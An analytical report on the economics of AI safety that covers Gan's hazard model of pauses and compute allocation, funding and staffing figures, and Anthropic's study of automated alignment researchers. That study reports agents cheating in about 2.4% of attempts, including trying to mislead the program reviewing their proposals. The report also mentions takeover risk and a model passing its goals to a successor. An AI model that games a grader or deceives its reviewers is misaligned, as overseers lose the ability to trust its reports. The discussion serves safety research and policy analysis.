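Gan works with hazard because, unlike probabilities, hazards from different months can be added together. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Conversely, a 75% probability means H = −ln(0.25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and a 40% probability means H = −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.511.

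The conversion also helps explain the project's limit of 1% a month. The project's example has three leading companies, and 0.511 spread over three companies and 18 months is about 0.95% per company per month. If the regime lengthened the takeoff period to 30 months, the average would have to stay below 0.6% to reach the same total.

At any moment, the hazard in Gan's model is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

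F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. S is safety knowledge.

The first term, h(F), which Gan calls state hazard, is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. The second term, step hazard, comes from moving up to a stronger model, which may behave in ways its developers have never seen. Its total depends on how far capability advances. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gan compares state hazard to the cold and thin air that a climber endures each day near a summit, and step hazard to the chance of falling on each stretch of the climb.

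Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and that the next advance carries a step hazard of 0.02 in total. A developer that makes the advance in two months incurs 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, while one that takes four months incurs 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. Halving the speed halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months, so the total step hazard stays at 0.02. The state hazard doubles because the developer spends twice as long with the current model.

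Slowing down therefore raises the danger unless the developer learns something in the extra time. Safety knowledge multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S), so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves them. If the slower developer learns that much before starting the advance, its total is 0.03 instead of 0.06, and the delay is worth it.

Gan has to assume the rest of the path. At full speed, the developer puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then rapidly, covering the second half of its range in the last three months. Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in that second half and divides the total equally between state and step hazard. By the end, the hazard is 1.20 a month, and one month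 at that rate would carry a 70% risk.

### Fitting the productivity of safety research

The model still needs a value for safety productivity, the amount of knowledge that a month of research adds. Nobody has measured it, so Gan works backwards, looking for the value that brings the total risk to 40%. He treats the safety-case regime as a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research keeps its usual 5% share and computing power stops growing. Afterwards, the developer follows the full-speed path unchanged.

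The answer is 0.0861 units of knowledge a month, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The sum works like this:

1. Without the pause, the cumulative hazard is 1.386.
2. Twelve months of research multiply all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
3. The model already in use stays dangerous during the pause. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, which adds 0.018.
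4. The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

Waiting costs little here because Gan gives the first model in the takeoff period a very low hazard.

Many forecasters think a starting risk of 75% is far too high, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also uses 25%. The cumulative hazard is then −ln(0.75) = 0.288. Gan lowers the risk under the safety-case regime from 40% to 10%, so that the regime removes the same share of the hazard as before. Cutting the hazard by 8.3% a month for twelve months leaves 0.288 × 0.356 = 0.102. The hazard of waiting shrinks in proportion and adds about 0.004, giving a total hazard of 0.106, or a risk of 10%.

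The productivity is the same in both cases because Gan chose the 10% figure to make them match; the AI Futures Project never gave it. If a forecaster starts at a 25% risk but thinks a year's pause would lower it only to 20%, their estimates imply that safety research removes about 2.3% of later hazard a month, roughly a quarter of Gan's rate.

### What a month of delay is worth

A short pause saves a share of all the hazard still ahead and adds the hazard of standing still. Per month, the cumulative hazard it saves is

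m × A − w

where m is the knowledge a month adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117. In probability, the first month of a pause lowers a 75% risk by about 2.9 percentage points. With a starting risk of 25%, the same month is worth about 1.8 points. The starting risk differs threefold, but the value of the first month differs by only about 60%.

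Pausing for a month helps less later in the takeoff, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is more dangerous to leave running. At the usual safety share, a month's pause stops helping about 15.9 months into an 18-month takeoff. The benefit also depends on how the developer uses the idle computing power. If the developer moves it from capability research to safety research, the first month saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all the computing power goes to customers, safety knowledge still grows at half its usual speed, and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

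The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view on timing. It objects to fixed limits on research computing power because they add most of their extra time early, when AI is less capable. It argues that extra time is more valuable later, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The basic model doesn't include this advantage of later time, because in it a month of safety research adds the same knowledge at every level of AI capability.

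Gan therefore changes that assumption and recalculates the best time to start a twelve-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, starting immediately is still best. If half of all knowledge also loses its value as models grow stronger, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. Even on these assumptions, which favour waiting, perfect timing lowers the risk by three percentage points, while a pause at either date lowers it by at least 45. To gain those three points, a real government would also have to recognise the best month when it came.

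### What safety work costs customers

Extra computing power speeds up learning much less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer learns some things by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it twentyfold, from 5% to 100%, makes learning 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74 times as fast. These diminishing returns are a guess, and several of the later results depend on them.

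Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a case where the extra computing power comes from customers and capability research continues at full speed. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Services are measured by an index that rises with computing power and model quality. If the developer keeps the safety share constant over time, this reallocation raises the share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. If the developer does most of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with the lower starting risk. Early work takes less from customers because there is less computing power to give up and the models are less useful. It also protects nearly the whole period ahead.

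Giving up more services brings diminishing returns. The risk falls to 36% when customers give up 34.5% of their services, but only to 30% when they give up 69.1%. At that level it is better to slow capability research as well, which lowers the risk to 21% for the same loss of services.

The other policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is to learn first and then resume. For up to a year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and holds capability constant. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. The other chips can go to safety or to customers. The table compares the policies, with losses as a share of what customers would have received at full speed.

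| Policy | Safety productivity | Risk left | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As fitted | 75% | None | None | None |
| Customers fund more safety work, mostly early | As fitted | 51% | About 5% | 0.37% | None |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then resume and share the spare chips with customers | As fitted | 8% | 52% | 4.1% | 7.5 months |
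| Learn for a year, then resume with all spare chips on safety | As fitted | 2% | All | 13% | 12 months |
| The same | 69% of the fitted value | 8% | All | 13% | 12 months |

Two easily confused policies each leave a risk of 8%. The cheaper one relies on safety research being as productive as the fitted estimate. The other costs about three times as much over five years, but reaches 8% even if research is only 69% as productive as that.

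The five-year losses look small partly because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling after the takeoff period, which puts most of the five years' services near the end. Losing every AI service for two and a half years counts as a 13% loss, but customers would probably consider it larger. The figures also leave out the services that a catastrophe would destroy.

Computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research, and taking it from customers doesn't always cause the smaller loss. Once the takeoff period ends, the developer no longer needs the chips it used for capability research. If customers can use all of those chips at once, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so taking chips from customers during the takeoff period causes a smaller loss than slowing research. If customers can't use them, delay does less harm, and research should give up some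 computing power too. The better source also depends on research's share of computing power. In the baseline, if that share is more than 64%, slowing research causes the smaller loss regardless of how many of the freed chips customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and the company's own use.

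### How much time rivals leave

These policies assume a year of lead, in which one regulated developer can slow down without anybody overtaking it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies that share the danger but compete for a commercial prize. If they race, they finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4%. That rule counts only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, so the racing companies move faster than is good even for their shareholders.

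Most of that gap in risk comes from the contest for the prize. Gan finds that removing the contest first would close more than 90% of it, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could keep racing, the risk would fall only to 54%. A company that adopts the slower pace alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would, because its rivals only partly slow down. These results depend partly on another fitted value, the strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on research.

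A country's lead over a foreign rival can shrink even while both have paused AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If only the leader stops, the follower has fewer of those ideas left to use as the gap closes, and it needs twelve months to catch up. But if both countries pause and keep installing chips, a follower that secretly resumes after two years needs less than six months.

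Each country then has less time to discover cheating and respond. With invented values for what the two countries gain and what monitoring costs, an agreement holds for about 19 months. It holds for 25 months if both countries also do matched safety research that the other can verify, and for 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The pause in *AI 2040* is meant to last five years. The exact figures mean little, but a treaty that limits research and lets computing power grow is likely to become harder to enforce over time.

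### When waiting is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (revised in January 2026), also separates risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. It shows that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when standing still isn't safe. Gan's model can also favour speed over delay if time brings little safety knowledge, so much of the argument about speed is about how fast people learn to make AI safe. If safety research achieves nothing and a regulator cuts capability research until the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18, the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points. At the allocation of computing power that Gan tests, slowing capability research stops lowering the risk once safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as the fit estimates.

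In the model, a full twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. Chips pile up during the pause, so the developer afterwards rushes through the most dangerous levels and spends less time at each. This is hard to believe as a safety benefit, and it depends on the assumption that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if danger rose more than in proportion to speed, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider. Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists such a stockpile of computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

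In both Bostrom's paper and Gan's, delay is worthwhile only if the safety gained by waiting exceeds the danger of waiting. Bostrom's paper also models several phases, in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Gan's calculation with rising productivity borrows that idea. The open question is how quickly safety research improves as AI does.

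Gan's model also leaves out the other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that Alexander counted against very long pauses. Stephen McAleese also counted them against such pauses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), because very advanced AI might help remove those dangers.

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of whether that matters. He puts the risk over a century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI, which leaves about 7% from everything else, or roughly 0.00006 a month if spread evenly. In Gan's model, the first month of a pause lowers the risk by 0.117, about two thousand times as much. But each further month at the start lowers it by 8.3% less than the one before, so after a little over seven years another month would add more risk than it removes. On these numbers, McAleese's point has almost no bearing on a one-year pause but could decide the case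 against one lasting decades. For somebody who thinks AI is nearly safe, extending the pause would start to add risk much sooner.

### How far to trust the fitted productivity

Gan calculated the figure of 8.3% a month from the 40%, and it has no other source. Getting 40% back out of the model therefore shows that the algebra works but provides no evidence about safety research. The 40% was only an illustration in a blog post, and Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates.

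Treating the safety-case regime as a pause probably overstates the productivity of research, because the AI Futures Project expects the regime to lower risk in other ways too. Companies would have a reason to choose safer designs that cost more, to monitor the AI systems they use internally, and to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Suppose these changes account for half of the drop in cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. A year of research then accounts for the other half, which implies a productivity of only about 3.3% a month.

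A difference of that size can make a policy impossible. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company, and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the total is 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as the fit (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises, and a productivity of 3.3% a month is well below that threshold.

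A strict limit can even increase the total risk when research is unproductive. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the developer in Gan's simulation falls 52 months behind schedule while it waits for enough knowledge to stay under the limit. The monthly risk is low, but it lasts so long that the total risk is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed.

Lifland's estimates for the same organisation provide a rough check on Gan's formula. Takeoff lasts six months longer under Plan C+ than under Plan D, and Lifland puts the takeover risk at 55% and 75% respectively. At Gan's fitted productivity, a six-month pause would lower a 75% risk to 57%, very close to Lifland's estimate. But Plan A adds about five years, which would lower the risk to about 3% by the same formula, compared with Lifland's 28%.

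The plans differ in more than time, so an exact match is unlikely. But Lifland gives Plan A far more safety research than the formula assumes and still expects much more risk to remain. In Gan's model, each month of research removes the same share of the remaining hazard. Real research may run out of easy problems, and governments can mishandle a treaty however good the research is. The fitted rate therefore looks more plausible for delays of a few months than for several years.

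Knowledge may also fail to carry over between models. Learning first helps only if a method that works on the first model in the takeoff period also works on every later one. If half of the knowledge loses its value along the way, the regulator can keep its two promises with a year of learning and then a safety-heavy restart only if research is at least 7% more productive than the fitted value. If all of the knowledge carries over, 69% of the fitted productivity is enough.

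The totals depend most on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The project's 75% covers the same period, and Gan argues for stopping there because an AI as good as the top experts, if people still control it, can help make its successors safe. At full speed, though, the final model has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month on the last day. If that hazard continued and safety research kept reducing it by 8.3% a month, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard, and catastrophe would be almost certain. For the policy that learns for 7.5 months, the same calculation adds 0.29 and raises the risk from 8% to about 31%.

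Gan also tests versions in which the danger continues, but scales the hazards down so that full speed still carries a 75% risk overall. This is a fair way to compare policies, and in those versions a year's pause with safety research still removes more than 50 percentage points of risk. But these tests can't show whether the remaining risk would be close to 8%, because that depends on what happens after the point where the model stops.

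## What extra money, people and AI labour buy

In Gan's model, time and computing power produce safety knowledge at a fixed rate, but a funder starts with money and has to find researchers, managers and machines before any research happens. Each step uses up some of the budget. These losses have probably grown lately, because money for AI safety is increasing much faster than the number of people who work on it.

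### How much money and how many people

The most useful recent list of philanthropic funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen and was current on 1 November. Together, these funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

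These totals mix grant records with plans and guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, for example, is Manifund's own estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another. A single funder's total also depends on which funding is counted. Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient in 2025 by adding two entire funds together, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field. On that narrower count, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025.

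Government money is smaller and harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history built from a table of dated events, lists grants up to June 2026, including $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and $76 million from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation combined. Its claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 depends on leaving out donors' annual totals. It lists only $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2024 and 2025. The US think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, at least $84 million a year.

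For companies, counts of safety staff are available, but spending figures are not. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people responsible for AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

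About 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 490 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures cover organisations known for safety work, so they miss many academics, and they include only 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Replacing those 85 with Olson's count of 373 would bring the technical total to about 900, though she may have used a looser definition of safety work.

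The technical headcount had been growing by about 21% a year, or 46% over two years, while Coefficient's commitments are growing sixfold over two years. Some of that money will pay for computing power or for work in later years, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

### Where a budget gets stuck

Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and most of the memos at the February summit also described talent as scarcer than money. One response is to pay more, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Higher pay attracts some newcomers, but much of the increase goes to people who were already doing the work.

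Suppose a laboratory employs ten researchers at $300,000 each, and a donor doubles its payroll from $3 million to $6 million. To attract staff, the laboratory raises everyone's pay by 20%, so the new payroll covers 16.7 people instead of 20. If the newcomers are half as productive in their first year, and the original ten spend a tenth of their time training them, the laboratory does the work of 12.3 experienced researchers that year, only 23% more than before. Once the newcomers are fully trained, the increase is 67%.

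Projects also need people to choose and manage them. Coefficient describes its staff time as the main limit on its impact. It has simplified its approvals, and it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Other funders have struggled to keep up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that confusion over its new process had stopped some recommended grants from going ahead. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August 2026, and the head of its programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not announced a successor or any awards.

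Still, some organisations can grow almost in proportion to their funding. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, plans to roughly triple its capacity with $68 million from Coefficient over three years, at least 2.7 times as much per year as Coefficient gave it before. Small projects can also be short of money. Reviewers for a new fund, grantmaking.ai, endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the fund's $1 million paid for only 33.

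Outside researchers can study models that anyone can download, or use commercial ones as customers do. But only the developer can let them work on a frontier model partway through its training, so a donor's money can't get them that access if the developer refuses.

Computing power is easier to buy, although Gan's model assumes that doubling the number of chips less than doubles the speed of learning. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Such pledges don't always turn into research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new "Superalignment" team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

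Results can also come years after the funding, or before it. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the publications they were meant to produce. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the number of papers a year rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, though the history lists only about $1 million in grants for it. Companies probably paid for much of that work through salaries, so grant records are a poor guide to how long research takes.

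### The same sum in three years

Coefficient argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. It also expects more donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for them. But future money may never arrive. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in half a year before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed in November 2022. Some recipients then had to return their grants.

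A donor with $10 million might instead invest it at 5% a year and spend it in three years, when it would have grown by 16%. But suppose there is a 25% chance that it would be too late to help by then, and that the total effort put into the problem has tripled. Under the logarithmic curve, each extra dollar would have a third of the effect. The later gift would therefore have 1.16 × 0.75 / 3 = 0.29 times the expected effect of the earlier one.

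With these invented numbers, waiting would be worthwhile only if AI made a dollar of research about 3.5 times as productive. The real threshold is higher, because cheaper research would also let everybody else do more, which would leave less for the donor to add.

### What automated researchers have done

An Anthropic study from August 2026 tested whether AI can do this kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, train small open models to behave better. They worked on ten failures:

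- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, which trick a model into helping with something harmful
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, choose a method, and write it up before seeing how well it worked. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. The rules barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

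On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for instance, would close half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark on which it brought no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

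The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never worked on. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

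This comparison favoured the agents, which could try something, see the score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues looked at how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. IFP reports that agents achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. That comparison is fairer, but it involved only two people.

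Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. These figures exclude the cost of chips for training the models and of the human work of choosing the benchmarks and building the system.

Another experiment came closer to what a developer would have to do during the takeoff period, when each model has to help align a stronger one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's permission, because it required an unfinished model.

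Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of them resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported as the best involved cheating. Anthropic made the agents, ran the study and used Claude to look for cheating, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. Anthropic has published the code and benchmarks.

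### Problems without a benchmark

Agents could work this quickly because every failure in the study had a test that gave a score within minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can write such a test for a failure nobody has thought of, and that some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks. The paper's term "well-characterized" is closer to what they found than the bolder title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

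The hardest judgment in safety research is whether the next model is safe enough to deploy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing this research could get that judgment wrong without anybody noticing, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Other sciences can correct such mistakes later, but if people deploy a dangerous model by mistake, they may never get the chance to correct it.

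Bowkis and colleagues also worry that agents with the same weights and training data will make the same mistakes. Several safety checks could then miss the same danger, as the layers of protection in the survival stories can fail together. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, and suggests that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on the methods people use to check AI research, such as ways of detecting a model that is hiding its goals. Work that is easy to check might then make harder work easier to check too. That seems right, but a person still has to decide how far a result on a test model applies to a much more capable one.

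The tasks that AI speeds up least limit the overall gain. Suppose AI speeds up half of safety research tenfold and leaves the rest, such as deciding what to measure, as slow as before. A year's work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed would only double.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that time is now worth more because models make safety research more productive. In Gan's model, doubling the knowledge that a month of research adds roughly doubles the benefit of the first month of a pause. But Amodei's argument also favours saving some of the delay for later, as does the AI Futures Project's case for slowing down late in the takeoff period. AI also speeds up capability research, and because progress there is easier to measure, Chen and colleagues fear that alignment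 will improve more slowly than capability.

The benefit of extra time depends on which work the agents do with it. IFP proposes that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety research or practical applications. That would use a delay better than letting the same agents continue capability research under a looser deadline.

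### Gains that cancel out

A grant adds less than it seems to if another funder would have paid for the same project. It can still add value, because the other funder can spend its money elsewhere. If the next project on that funder's list is 70% as good, the grant achieves 70% of its apparent value. Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals, so it presumably has other uses for any money that another donor saves it. A donor can also try to attract money from others. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, offered $10 million to a new grantmaking platform called Lightcone Commons on condition that others gave $10 million too.

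The same problem arises with people, and it may be worse. An organisation that hires a researcher from another safety team adds only the difference between what the researcher achieves in the two jobs. The old team may also take months to find a replacement.

Safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, grew partly out of safety research in 2016 and 2017. It has since become standard practice, and the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The technique made models easier to control and more useful as products, which probably brought in more investment. Grants can have similar effects. In 2017, $30 million of Open Philanthropy's $43.2 million for technical safety went to a single grant for the general support of OpenAI, which is now one of the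 leading developers.

At Gan's fitted rate, a day of safety research removes about 0.29% of later hazard. A method that removes 1% of the hazard therefore does net harm if it also brings the takeoff period forward by more than three and a half days. The fitted rate is very uncertain, but one project rarely moves the whole industry by several days, so this matters mainly for techniques that every developer adopts.

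### Could safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work could make an AI disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones if she fell without it, but the chalk may let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her.

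Safety work would make the expected outcome worse, like the chalk, if three premises hold. The first is that AI is certain to have a serious failure at some point, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful. If all three are true, and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't do safety work.

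The most direct reply is that safety work may prevent the failure altogether. Suppose that without safety work, a serious failure is certain and has a 20% chance of being an existential catastrophe. With it, any first failure comes later and has a 30% chance of being one. If failure is still certain, safety work raises the risk of existential catastrophe from 20% to 30%. But if it also gives humanity a 50% chance of never having such a failure, the risk falls to 15%. In this example, safety work reduces the risk if it gives humanity more than a one-in-three chance of avoiding failure for good.

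Cappelen and colleagues think that chance is small. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and it has to become almost perfect as AI becomes more powerful, while causing damage takes little precision. AI could help with safety, but if its power to do harm got ahead even briefly, that might be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will hold forever, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will hold for a shorter period, such as until AI systems can reliably take over the work of making their successors safe.

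Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure. Better defences against engineered viruses or cyberattacks, which IFP recommends, would do this however powerful AI is at the time. A third reply is that people may learn enough from the first failure to prevent later ones. They can also learn from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell far short of the paper's threshold of 10,000 deaths. IFP cites recent incidents of this kind as evidence that companies already struggle to control their models.

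The argument is strongest against methods that make a dangerous system look safe enough to keep building on. It gives no reason to oppose a halt to development, because a halt would stop AI from becoming more capable.

### From a grant to researcher-years

These losses multiply. The table converts a $10 million grant into effective researcher-years, meaning years of an experienced safety researcher's work that would not have happened without the grant. The pay is for 2,000 hours at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, and the fee is roughly what Lightcone Commons charges. The other figures are illustrative guesses.

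| Step | Assumption | Multiply by | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 5% goes to the people who evaluate and handle the grant | 0.95 | |
| Cost of a year's work | $300,000 in pay, plus $200,000 for computing power, managers and offices | $9.5 million / $500,000 | 19.0 |
| Displaced money | 30% chance that another funder would have paid, and that its next project is 70% as good | 0.91 | 17.3 |
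| Displaced people | A third of the staff would have done equally useful safety work elsewhere | 0.67 | 11.5 |
| Inexperience | The staff average 60% of an experienced researcher's output | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Hiring and training | These take a tenth of the team's time | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Delay | A fifth of the results come too late to affect anything | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Capability spillovers | Faster AI development cancels a tenth of the benefit | 0.9 | 4.5 |
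| AI labour | AI speeds up half of the work tenfold | 1.82 | 8.1 |

Each effective researcher-year costs about $2.2 million without AI labour, more than four times the $500,000 it seemed to cost, and about $1.2 million with it. An established team whose new staff need no training could avoid the losses from inexperience and hiring, and so get nearly twice as many effective researcher-years. The table leaves out what newly trained people achieve after the grant ends, so it undervalues programmes whose main purpose is to bring people into the field.

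A donor could instead spend the whole $10 million on agents at $4 an hour. That would buy 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 working years, if somebody else paid for the chips. The agents in Anthropic's study worked on only ten failures and used at most 240 hours on each. The money would pay for more than 10,000 runs of that length, but the donor would run out of problems with good benchmarks long before spending it all.

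## Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation

How far a grant lowers the risk depends on how many researcher-years it buys and on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. A funder can account for this uncertainty by describing a few possible worlds, estimating the risk in each with and without the extra effort, and averaging the results.

### Three possible worlds

In an easy world, the testing that companies do anyway makes AI nearly safe. In a middling world, the outcome depends on how much safety work people do. In a hard world, almost nothing people could do in time would be enough. The table uses invented numbers, and each weight is the probability that we live in that world.

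| World | Weight | Risk at expected effort | Risk at doubled effort | Adds to baseline risk (points) | Adds to gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 30% | 24% | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 90% | 89% | 18.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 30.8 | 2.8 |

The baseline risk is 30.8%, and doubling the effort lowers it by 2.8 percentage points. The hard world accounts for 58% of the risk but only 7% of that reduction, while the middling world accounts for 86% of the reduction.

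Suppose bad news persuades the funder to swap the weights of the middling and hard worlds. The baseline risk rises to 42.8%, but the gain from doubling the effort falls to 1.8 percentage points. Extra effort doesn't necessarily achieve more when the risk is higher, because the added risk may come from a world where effort achieves little.

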